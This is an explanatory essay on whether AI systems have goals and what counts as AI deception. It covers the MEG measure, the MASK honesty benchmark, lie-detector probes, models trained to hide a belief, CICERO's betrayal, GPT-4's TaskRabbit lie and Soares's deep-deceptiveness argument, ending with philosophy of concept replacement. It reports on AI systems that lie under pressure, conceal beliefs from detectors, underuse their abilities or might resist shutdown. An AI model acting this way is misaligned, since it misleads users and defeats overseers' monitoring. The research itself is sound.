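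Nate Soares uses the steering description in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023). An AI wants an outcome in this sense if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He makes no claim about what happens inside it. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. The chess program steers only on the board and does nothing to stop its owner from switching it off. Soares accepts that wanting comes in degrees.

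His main claim is that AI systems can't become good at long, difficult projects without also wanting things more in this sense. Such projects keep running into unexpected obstacles, so a system that finishes one has to keep returning to its target. He adds that the target needn't be the one developers trained the system to pursue. Similarly, early humans behaved as if they wanted to spread their genes, but their descendants invented birth control. He also warns that a system good at getting round obstacles may treat people who try to shut it down as another obstacle.

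One commenter imagined a language model that gives good advice on how to achieve some outcome X despite obstacles. If the model were connected to machinery that carried out its advice, it would want X by Soares's definition. The commenter thought this kind of wanting was harmless and that a model could do long tasks without any other kind. A defender replied that an AI that wants whatever its prompt tells it to want would be very safe, but would still want things.

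These two could agree that the model would get round obstacles to X when asked. They could still disagree about whether capable systems will drop X when the request changes or keep some target of their own across situations. Soares's definition covers both kinds of system, though his warning about shutdown is mainly about systems that keep their own target. Another critic asked him for predictions that would distinguish his theory from others, and predicted in return that AI systems would manage long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without any general target that persists across situations.

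### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns the predictive description into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It starts from Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute mental states such as goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

In their simplest example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. It sees which one and moves left or right. To find out how far the mouse is pursuing cheese, we do the following:

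1. Choose a utility function *U*, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. Take every average utility that the mouse could achieve, from always missing the cheese to always getting it. For each one, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. (A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation.)
3. Pick the one of these policies that best predicts what the mouse does, and measure how much better it predicts than random guessing.

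Including every level of success in step 2 allows for a mouse that pursues cheese clumsily. In symbols,

MEG*ᵤ*(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( log π′(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here π is the mouse's real policy, and π′ ranges over the policies from step 2. The sum covers every decision. For each one, *d* is the action taken, *s* is what the mouse can observe, and *n* is the number of available actions. E_π is the average over what the mouse really does.

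For a single decision, π′ gives each action a probability proportional to *e*^(β*u*), where *u* is the action's expected utility and β is how reliably the policy favours better actions. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that action a probability of 80%, which requires β = log 2. The average log-probability of that prediction is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. For random guessing, the average is log ½, or about −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19.

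A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores zero. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this could give such a mouse a negative score.

The maximum MEG score grows with the number of decisions and options. A chess player with 30 legal moves on each of 40 turns could score up to 40 × log 30, or about 136. MEG measures how much evidence the behaviour gives that the system is pursuing something. A long game can give more evidence than one step, so the higher score doesn't mean that the player cares about winning 200 times as much as the mouse cares about cheese.

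If we don't know what a system might be pursuing, we can search for the utility function that best predicts its behavior. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on a small grid where a program has to reach a target without being blown over a cliff. They widened the target from one square to four and measured an optimal program at each width. Its MEG for the true scoring rule fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies could hit the wider target, so hitting it was weaker evidence of pursuit. But its MEG for the best utility function they could find stayed between 32 and 36. The program always headed for the nearest part of the target, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its route better than the true scoring rule did.

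The score also depends on which outcomes we consider. If the utility function may refer to the system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation can get the maximum score. A chess program that always played the alphabetically first legal move could get it, because we could choose a utility function that rewards those moves. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little.

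"Measuring Goal-Directedness" also acknowledges that MEG describes a system only in the situations it meets. Two nearly identical programs can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of a grid. We therefore can't tell from a high score what a system will do in a new situation, which is what people worried about AI goals most want to know.

### Does the model do its best?

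A weak chess program gets a low MEG for winning even if it tries as hard as it can. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate trying from ability. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*_c − *R*₀)

where *R* is the system's average performance, *R*₀ is the performance of random actions, and *R*_c is the best performance possible with the system's abilities. Suppose that a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. If random choices give an average of 15 cm, the model averages 16.5 cm, and full use of its abilities would give 17 cm, it scores 1.5/2, or 0.75.

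Estimating *R*_c is the difficult part. In one of their tasks, a model gets three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure each block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. For a 9 cm block, a single reading is typically off by about 0.9 cm, while the average of nine readings is typically off by about 0.3 cm. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured that carefully while building.

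In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Sometimes they also had to build the towers while the environment replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and interrupted them with passages from Wikipedia. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

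Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was only one step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell well short of what its measuring skill would have allowed.

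Conversation length doesn't fully explain why the models did worse when they had to organize the steps themselves. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

The method assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model is careless when estimating one block's height, it will seem less able than it is, and its score will be too high. The score also covers only the task in the prompt. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity effectively. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare it to the way people and animals balance a task against saving energy.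 All eight models are now old, so the method will stay relevant longer than the ranking.

### Looking for the map inside a model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with a search for internal representations. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, a text map of a grid and asked it to walk to a marked square one step at a time. The model made optimal moves 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just repeating moves that suit one layout.

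The model also went after keys it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the square every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Both "it wants to reach the square" and "it wants to reach the square and also likes keys" fit most of its moves, but only the second predicts the detours.

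A mistaken move might mean that the model isn't trying to reach the square, or that it is wrong about where things are. To find out which, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe, a small network that predicts what each square contains from the model's internal activity. The probe got about 70% of squares right and usually placed the model and its target close to their true positions. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the map decoded by the probe. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map.

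This is some evidence that the model was acting sensibly on a blurred picture of the grid. But often two of the four directions lead towards a target, so a fair number of mistaken moves would fit the decoded map by chance. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did (about 87% against 82.5%). Arghal and colleagues think this is because they reduced each blurred position to a single square.

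A representation that a probe can read may not affect the model's behavior. To test whether this one did, the researchers replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid in which the model or the target had moved. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activity in all layers at once and at particular places in the text. Editing a single layer at the places where the probe had read the map had no effect. So they found a representation of the target, but not a part of the model that works like the chess program's scoring rule.

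### Goal realism and goal reductionism

A 2024 dispute about scheming raised the question of whether AI systems have such a part. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), criticizes an argument from a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. According to this argument, a schemer, which only pretends to be aligned, could have almost any purpose, while a non-schemer's motives must be benign. There therefore seem to be more possible schemers than non-schemers, so training seems more likely to produce a schemer. Turner sided with Belrose and Pope in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, and wrote that the argument provides roughly zero evidence.

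The argument relies on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to each possibility when we have no reason to favour any of them. The results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If a factory makes cubes with sides of up to a metre, and we treat all side lengths as equally likely, there is a 1/2 chance that a cube's side is under half a metre. If we treat all volumes as equally likely, the chance is only 1/8.

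The philosopher Michael Huemer proposed applying the principle of indifference only to whatever explains the rest. If an AI's goal explains its behaviour, then we should count possible goals, and the argument for scheming may survive. Belrose and Pope call the view that goals explain behaviour **goal realism**. They prefer **goal reductionism**, on which talk about goals is only a way of describing and predicting patterns of behaviour. Belrose later called this part of the essay "an argument in the alternative", so anyone who already rejects the principle of indifference can ignore it.

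The realist's claim, stated without the word "goal", is that some part of the system represents an outcome and the rest computes how to reach it. Changing the part that represents the outcome would make the whole system pursue something else. The reductionist claims that training gives a system many tendencies to act in certain ways in certain circumstances. "It pursues X" summarizes these tendencies, but no part of the system has to correspond to X.

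Stated like this, the claims need not conflict, because they can be true of different systems. The realist's description fits the strong chess program, and the reductionist's fits the list of moves. One commenter thought the essay's case against realism was probably mostly right about language models but wrong about humans. If both sides accept that systems differ in this way, they can set aside the general question of what goals really are, but they still have to ask which kind of system training produces.

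The answer matters for behaviour in new situations. The strong program and the list play the same moves on an ordinary board, but from an unfamiliar starting position the program can search for a way to win, while the list has no entry. Similarly, an AI with a separate representation of a bad outcome might find clever new ways to reach it. An AI with only a collection of tendencies might still do something harmful in a new situation, but it would be less likely to adapt if its first attempt failed. Scheming requires adapting, because a schemer has to keep its plans hidden from people who change their tests.

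Existing examples don't easily distinguish the two. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran to the right-hand end anyway. It might have represented that end as its destination, or just learned to run right. One could tell these apart by building levels where the program must first go left to reach the right-hand end.

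Reductionism doesn't defeat the counting argument by itself, because one can count patterns of behaviour instead of goals, and many patterns would look fine in training and differ afterwards. Belrose and Pope object to this kind of counting too. They argue that far more functions memorize the training data than generalize from it, so the same reasoning would wrongly imply that neural networks almost always fail on new data.

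A critic used this example to argue the opposite. Neural networks may generalize because training favours compact solutions, and a general search procedure with a replaceable target is a compact solution to many problems. The strong chess program is much shorter than the list of its moves. If the critic is right, the reason networks generalize is also a reason to expect the structure the realist describes. The argument doesn't show which target the search would have, so it doesn't restore Carlsmith's conclusion.

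Both sides can therefore restate much of their dispute as a question about what researchers would find inside trained systems. Researchers could look for a part that represents an outcome, change it, and see whether the system competently pursues the new outcome in situations unlike its training. The realist's description of that system would gain support if one small change redirected it everywhere, and the reductionist's would if researchers had to change its behaviour one situation at a time. GPT-OSS-20B doesn't clearly fit either description so far. It could handle rotated grids, which a plain list of moves couldn't, but Arghal and colleagues could redirect it only by editing every layer at once.

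## What can replace the word "deception"?

People who disagree about whether an AI system has goals usually also disagree about whether it can intend to mislead anyone. Some researchers therefore define "deception" without mentioning intention, while others try to measure the intention or belief behind a statement.

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's chatbot whether a tent is waterproof. The chatbot replies that it is completely waterproof, and she buys it. In fact, the tent keeps out only light rain. Suppose we also know the following:

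- The developers trained the chatbot by rewarding it for sales, and it tells every customer the same thing.
- When someone asks about the tent in a plain factual quiz, it answers correctly that the tent keeps out only light rain.
- It still calls the tent completely waterproof when customers say they have already bought one and can't return it.
- A lie detector that reads the chatbot's internal activity finds nothing unusual during the reply.

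Whether the chatbot deceived the customer depends on which of four replacements for the word we use.

Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues gave the broadest definition in their 2023 survey *AI Deception*, which has the same name as the 2025 survey that leaves out intention. They say a system deceives people if it regularly causes them to hold false beliefs as a way of achieving something other than telling the truth. The chatbot deceived the customer in this sense, because its training to sell causes it to regularly give people a false belief.

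F. R. Ward and colleagues, also in 2023, defined deception as intentionally causing a false belief, and formalized this using causal games, mathematical models of how agents' decisions affect each other. One way to test for intention is to change what the false belief would achieve and see whether the reply changes. The chatbot gives the same reply when there is no longer a sale to make, so it probably wasn't trying to make the customer believe anything.

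A third replacement is "saying something that contradicts one's own measured belief", which is how the MASK benchmark identifies lies. If we treat the quiz answer as what the chatbot believes, then the chatbot lied to the customer.

The fourth replacement is an internal state that a detector can find. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes deception roughly this way, as a statement that contradicts the model's internal representations. The detector found nothing, so either the chatbot didn't deceive the customer in this sense or the detector missed it.

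Changing one fact at a time changes the verdicts. If the chatbot had also called the tent waterproof in the quiz, it would have been mistaken by MASK's standard, but Park and colleagues could still call it deceptive. If it had made the false claim to only one customer in thousands, the claim could still count as a lie by MASK's standard, but there would be no regular pattern. If it had told her, truthfully, that climbers had taken the tent up Everest, in order to make her think it was waterproof, that would be deception by Ward's definition. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of AI agents under pressure, separates such cases by defining different targets for falsification, concealment and equivocation.

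### Deception without beliefs or goals

Park and colleagues chose their definition because people disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs or goals. They think that, to reduce risks, we should ask whether we would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human. One of their examples is CICERO, an AI system that Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England to help if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. The promise was useful only because England believed it, so this looks like deception by Ward's definition too.

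But the broad definition also covers a language model that repeats a common misconception, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles can give you arthritis. Park and colleagues include this because the model learned to imitate text rather than to find out what is true. If the model has no better information, most people would call this an error rather than deception. Applying the definition also requires saying what outcome a system is pursuing, though one can often infer this from how developers trained it, without deciding what the system wants.

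In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind give a reason for a narrower definition. They accept that a chatbot's flattery can do serious harm, but developers can measure flattery in its replies and train against it, whether or not the chatbot intends anything. A system that deceives strategically might recognize such tests and try to defeat them, so developers need another way to detect its deception.

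### The MASK benchmark

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, set out to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They complain that many so-called honesty tests only check whether a model's answers are correct, which makes a model seem more honest simply because it knows more. MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. It has 1,500 examples, each about a fact that one can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. For each example, the researchers do the following:

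1. They give the model a prompt that creates a reason to lie, such as a request to write a press statement for someone whom the truth would embarrass.
2. They ask about the same fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief.
3. A second language model reads all the replies and records which answer, if any, each one commits to.
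4. A program compares the answers. If the model committed itself under pressure to something that contradicts its belief, it lied.

A model that dodges the question, or has no consistent belief, doesn't count as lying. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six types of pressure prompt. Some ask the model to invent statistics or to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. Another type privately tells the model the facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. For this type, the researchers skip the neutral questions because they assume the model believes its instructions.

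Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Grok 2 in 63%. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of examples. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). The scoring may explain part of the second correlation, since smaller models more often lack a consistent belief and so can't be scored as lying. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so we can infer little about current models from these rates.

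To check their method, the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automatic verdicts matched their labels 86.4% of the time. They also removed the pressure to lie and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied in its earlier answers. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of cases.

Ren and colleagues' definition of lying requires an intent to make someone believe the statement, but their procedure doesn't check for that intent. They say they built it into the examples by choosing situations where somebody could plausibly use the output to mislead people.

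### Why it is hard to label an example as deceptive

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda doubt that such labels are reliable enough for testing a deception detector. A test needs examples we can confidently call deceptive or honest. The deceptive ones should involve strategic deception, which they define as "systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome". They argue that nobody has enough such examples, for three main reasons.

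Some apparent deception is only a reflex. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then play in the garden. Perhaps it wants its owner to believe something false, but it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, the second explanation seems more likely. Similarly, a model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything, and the same seems true of the tent chatbot.

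Models also role-play. In one MASK example, the prompt casts the model as a US Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House after a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said yes, but its reply also described the agent snapping to attention and locking eyes with the President. MASK counts this as dishonest, but Gemini may have been writing lines for a lying character, which an author can do without lying to the reader. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use, and the larger and newer ones mostly found them far less plausible than prompts from real users. Smith and colleagues concede that asking the question may itself have made the models suspicious.

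The third difficulty is that a prompt can change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to get it to say anything else, but it almost always dropped a MASK character when they told it to stop role-playing. If Gemini really believed it was Qwen, it was mistaken about its identity rather than lying. Anyone who compared its statement with its answer in an ordinary conversation would still record a lie.

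Even a deliberately false answer may not be an attempt to deceive. In another test, a user said that the right answer to a multiple-choice question would help him make a weapon, and told the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt his plan. A model trying to make him believe the answer would be unlikely to tell him this, though Smith and colleagues allow that it may have intended to deceive him but been unable to conceal it.

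Ren and colleagues anticipated some of these problems and tried to avoid obviously fictional settings and prompts that might change a model's beliefs. GPT-4o's admissions suggest that it could tell its statements were false. But an actor will also say after a play that his lines were untrue, so the admissions are weak evidence of intent.

Park and colleagues answer the role-play objection differently. They argue that an AI system can learn to adopt deceptive roles, sometimes unexpectedly, and that the person it misleads is no better off because it was playing a role. This is convincing when the system misleads a real customer, but less so when the only person to mislead is a fictional President.

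Smith and colleagues considered several ways round the labelling problem and thought that none was enough alone. We could look for statements that a model believes to be false and ignore its intentions, but role-play and changing beliefs would still make labelling hard. We could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. That works well if the model writes down a plan to deceive someone, but we would label any deception it doesn't write down as honest. Smith and colleagues were more hopeful about studying AI agents, which act as well as talk. If a model contradicts itself in two conversations, we may not know which statement it believes, but an agent's actions can show which belief it relies on.

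### What do lie detectors detect?

A detector that reads a model's internal activity still depends on a definition of deception, because somebody has to decide which training examples count as deception.

One common method is to tell a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then give it the same factual statement in both cases. Researchers train a probe to predict from the model's internal activity which instruction the model received. They ignore the activity on the last few words of each statement, so the probe can't simply rely on whether the statement is true. For "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", the probe might use only the activity up to "The blue whale is the". In early tests, such probes scored above 0.96 at recognizing deliberately poor work and lies about insider trading, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

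Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested this kind of probe on ten sets of examples with Gemma 2 9B. The probe's average score was 0.689, and on MASK's "known facts" it scored 0.374, worse than guessing. They then trained 2,000 probes in different ways and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The best single set of instructions raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each set of examples raised it to 0.797, though this overstates performance because they chose the probes after seeing the results.

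They conclude that organizations should decide which kinds of deception worry them and train separate probes for those. This amounts to tabooing the word before building the detector. Otherwise, the detector will reflect whatever meaning of "deceptive" its builders' instructions happened to convey.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to ensure that the models they tested believed the opposite of what they said. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. One version believed its user was a woman. It used feminine endings when translating her sentences into French, but when she asked, it said it had no information about her gender. Its written reasoning showed that it knew it was concealing the belief. This is much better evidence than two contradictory replies, because the belief also affected what the model did.

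When the researchers merely instructed the original models to lie, detectors that used internal activity or word probabilities had a median accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. On the specially trained models, this fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning still scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues point out that they had selected models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. Proving that a model holds a belief it denies already requires some way to detect the lie, so nobody can test a detector on lies that leave no trace.

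They also found a calibration error in the earlier probe research. The probe was supposed to catch at least 96% of lies while raising false alarms on 1% of honest replies, but after correction it caught 73.2%. They think lie detectors may still be useful alongside other checks, but that nobody can yet use one to say with confidence what a model believes. If a detector finds nothing in the tent chatbot, that is only weak evidence that the chatbot is honest.

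### Has anyone shown that a model was deceptive?

Summerfield and colleagues, who compared research on AI scheming to research on ape language, set a standard much like the one in "Did you lie?". They say an agent deceives only if it misleads another agent with false information while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. They advise researchers to be careful with the word "deception" if an experiment can't establish both conditions, and they single out Ward's formal definition as a good example.

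Their paper makes four criticisms of the evidence available in mid-2025. Researchers relied too much on anecdotes, often had no proper control conditions, didn't say clearly what would count as scheming, and described models as though they obviously had beliefs and desires.

In a famous anecdote, GPT-4 told a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit that it had poor eyesight, so that he would solve a test meant to keep bots out. Park and colleagues use this as an example of strategic deception. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. The prompts aren't public, so outsiders don't know whether the researcher also hinted that the model should lie. The model could still have produced the lie itself, but we can learn little from this anecdote about how often it would lie unprompted.

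In discussing controls, they describe a study in which researchers told models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and the models did. The researchers presented this as a warning about models that hide their abilities, but we would also expect it from models that follow instructions. They make a similar point about tests in which researchers tell a model both to finish its task at all costs and to shut itself down. As a control, we could tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If it wavered just as often, the wavering in the shutdown test might have nothing to do with a wish to survive.

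Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the objection that we should accept weaker evidence of scheming because it could be catastrophic. They answer that judging evidence by how much is at stake leads to groupthink and damages the field's credibility. This seems right about what researchers should claim, but developers can reasonably take precautions against a danger without claiming to have shown that it exists.

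Another objection is that a model can scheme *because* someone instructed it to. Summerfield and colleagues reply that this would be much less worrying than a model forming harmful goals of its own, and that "scheming" would then be the wrong word. Avoiding the word helps here, because both sides can agree that a model did something harmful after a certain instruction, and then ask how it behaves without that instruction. The models in "Did you lie?" come close to Summerfield and colleagues' standard for deception, but researchers trained them to behave this way, so they are evidence that a model can hide a belief but not that one will start doing so by itself.

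### Misleading people without a deceptive thought

Most attempts to detect deception look for a thought or internal state that we could recognize as deceptive. In 2023, Nate Soares argued that a dangerous AI might have no such thought or state, an argument known as "deep deceptiveness".

Suppose developers train an AI until it has no thoughts they would recognize as deceptive. The AI might still achieve its objectives more easily if the people in charge of it believed something false. Training its thoughts doesn't change that, because it is a fact about the AI's situation. The AI also has general problem-solving skills, which it learned on ordinary tasks and which its developers want it to have. Soares worries that it could combine these skills in a new way and arrive at a plan that works only because people have a false belief, even though no step in its thinking looked like an attempt to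 mislead them.

He thinks it would be hard to train this out. Learning to avoid openly deceptive thoughts takes little away from an AI, but it would lose much of its intelligence if it learned never to combine its skills in new ways. He therefore wouldn't be very reassured if a less capable AI seemed free of deception. He gives the analogy of people who would refuse to stab a hundred civilians but might still drop a bomb that kills tens of thousands, because the more abstract act may not trigger the same aversion.

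The four replacements give different results for such an AI. A detector trained on recognizably deceptive thoughts would miss it. So would a comparison of its statements with its beliefs, if it never said anything it believed to be false. Park and colleagues' definition would cover it if the false beliefs formed a pattern, though somebody would first have to discover that they were false. Ward's definition would cover it if "intentionally" means only that the AI chose its plan because of what people would believe, but not if the word requires a conscious-seeming thought about misleading people. We could test whether the AI chose its plan for that reason by changing the effects of people's beliefs and seeing whether the plan changes.

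One objection is that such a plan would hardly work unless something in the AI kept track of what people were likely to believe, and researchers could look for that even if they found no deceptive thoughts. But the information needn't be in one place. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which one piece moves so that another can attack. The program may have no part that represents "discovered attack", because each one results from its search for good moves. They don't think language models work in exactly this way, and in 2025 they wrote that models still needed written reasoning for complicated deception. So the example makes Soares's worry more plausible for future systems, but doesn't show that it applies to existing ones.

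Soares also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the AI's aversion to deception stays shallow while its other abilities become more general. If the AI learned why its developers object to misleading people, it could use its general intelligence to recognize the same problem in an unfamiliar plan. After all, some people would refuse to drop the bomb. Soares illustrates his argument with a story about an imagined AI, not an experiment, and he calls the story's details unlikely. His argument therefore doesn't show which outcome to expect, but it does give developers a reason not to predict either outcome from tests on weaker systems.

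He sees two general solutions. Developers could build an AI that really wouldn't further its objectives by misleading people, or they could understand its thinking well enough to make sure that its skills never combine in this way. The first solution revives the dispute about goals, because someone who thinks that AI systems have only a collection of tendencies will doubt that they have stable objectives for deception to serve. Both sides could still agree to check whether people who rely on an AI end up with true beliefs about what it has done.

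## Does a testable replacement lose what the word was tracking?

The tent chatbot deceived its customer under some replacements for "deception" but not others. A researcher could choose the most useful replacement, but may then end up studying whatever its test picks out instead of the deception people could recognize long before anyone proposed a test. Philosophers and psychologists have argued about this kind of loss since the 1920s, mostly with simpler examples such as length, warmth and water.

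### When the test becomes the meaning

Bridgman, the physicist who claimed that a concept is synonymous with a set of operations, had a practical reason to care about measurement. In his Harvard laboratory he produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and all the known gauges broke down, so he had to invent a new way to measure pressure before he could say what pressure he had reached. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Einstein's special theory of relativity shook him. Physicists had assumed they knew what it means for two distant events to happen at the same time, although nobody had said how to check.

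Bridgman concluded that different measuring procedures give different concepts. We measure a football pitch with a tape, but we calculate the distance to the moon from the time light takes to get there and back. Strictly, he thought, these are two concepts that share the name "length". If the two procedures give the same number wherever both can be used, that is only a practical reason to keep one name.

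Hardly any philosophers now accept this as a theory of meaning. If "temperature" means whatever a certain thermometer shows, then that thermometer can't be wrong. Bridgman himself accepted that some useful concepts, such as the stress inside a solid body, have no direct measurement procedure. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that science would end up with endless separate concepts of length and temperature, when one of its aims is to describe nature with few concepts. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his claim was "obviously going too far when taken out of context".

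Josiah Wedgwood's 18th-century temperature scale shows why it matters that a measure can be wrong. Wedgwood, a potter, couldn't use a mercury thermometer in his kilns because they were hot enough to boil the mercury and melt the glass. He noticed that clay shrinks in great heat, assumed that the shrinkage was proportional to the temperature, and built a scale on that assumption. When he later converted the scale to Fahrenheit, the figure for his air furnace was 21,877 degrees, more than twice the temperature of the sun's surface.

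The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected to some of Wedgwood's other figures. Wedgwood's scale put the melting point of silver at about four and a half times red heat, but chemists who had ruined silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red. If "temperature" in a kiln had meant only the shrinkage of clay, Daniell would have had no grounds to object. Nobody had a settled theory of temperature at the time, but people knew that burning more fuel gives more heat and that a hot object warms a cooler one beside it. This was enough to show that the clay scale was wrong.

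### Strawson's charge against Carnap

Carnap's explication is less drastic than Bridgman's proposal. It means "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). To a sufficient degree, the new concept must be usable in most cases where people used the old one, have explicit rules of use, help in stating general laws, and be simple. Carnap's example is replacing "warmer", judged by how things feel, with "temperature", measured by a thermometer.

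In 1963 the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that replacing a puzzling concept with one designed for science cannot solve a typical philosophical problem, and that to do so is "to change the subject". He compared it to offering a textbook on physiology to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, argues that Strawson's argument was more careful than this famous phrase suggests. Suppose a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. It can't be both, and there seems no reason to say that only one of them is wrong, so it seems that the plate can't be either. If we replace "warm" with "has a high temperature", the puzzle disappears, because a thermometer will show that one of them has misjudged the plate. But we still don't know which step in the original reasoning was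 mistaken, or why it looked convincing. The new concept avoids the puzzle because it serves a narrower purpose than the old one.

Carnap replied that a natural language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes, and that nobody would criticize a bacteriologist for using a microtome (a machine that cuts very thin slices) instead. The philosopher Patrick Maher pointed out that the bacteriologist's problem was not about the pocketknife, and that a microtome won't help somebody who wants to know how to use a pocketknife properly.

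Whether a replacement changes the subject depends on what the person wanted to know. When astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006 and excluded Pluto, they wanted a principled way to classify objects in the solar system, so they lost nothing they needed. Similarly, a researcher who wants to know how often a model contradicts its answers to neutral questions can use the MASK benchmark. But someone who asks whether AI systems lie to us and is given a MASK score may fairly suspect that it measures something else.

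Pinder also distinguishes full explication, in which the new concept replaces the old one for some theoretical purpose, from partial explication, in which people keep using both. Strawson's charge applies mainly to full explication. If we keep both concepts, we can prove something about the precise one and then ask whether the old one is similar enough for the result to carry over. This suggests tabooing a word only while looking for a replacement, then lifting the ban to compare the two. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda did something like this when they objected that MASK counts a model as dishonest when it may only be writing lines for a lying character. They could make that objection only because they still had the ordinary idea of a lie.

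### Water and Gödel

The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam raised a different difficulty in the 1970s by arguing that a word can refer to something even if its users would describe that thing wrongly.

Putnam imagined a planet much like ours, where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, which he called XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam argued that people on Earth were still talking about H₂O when they said "water", because they had attached the word to the liquid in their own lakes. Suppose they had tabooed "water" and replaced it with "the clear, tasteless liquid that fills lakes and quenches thirst". That description fits XYZ equally well, so they would have lost a word that applied only to H₂O and had no way to notice.

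Kripke's example was the logician Kurt Gödel. Many people know only that Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose an unknown man called Schmidt had found the proof and Gödel had stolen the manuscript. When these people said "Gödel", they would still be talking about Gödel and would have a false belief about him. If "Gödel" meant "whoever proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", they would be talking about Schmidt.

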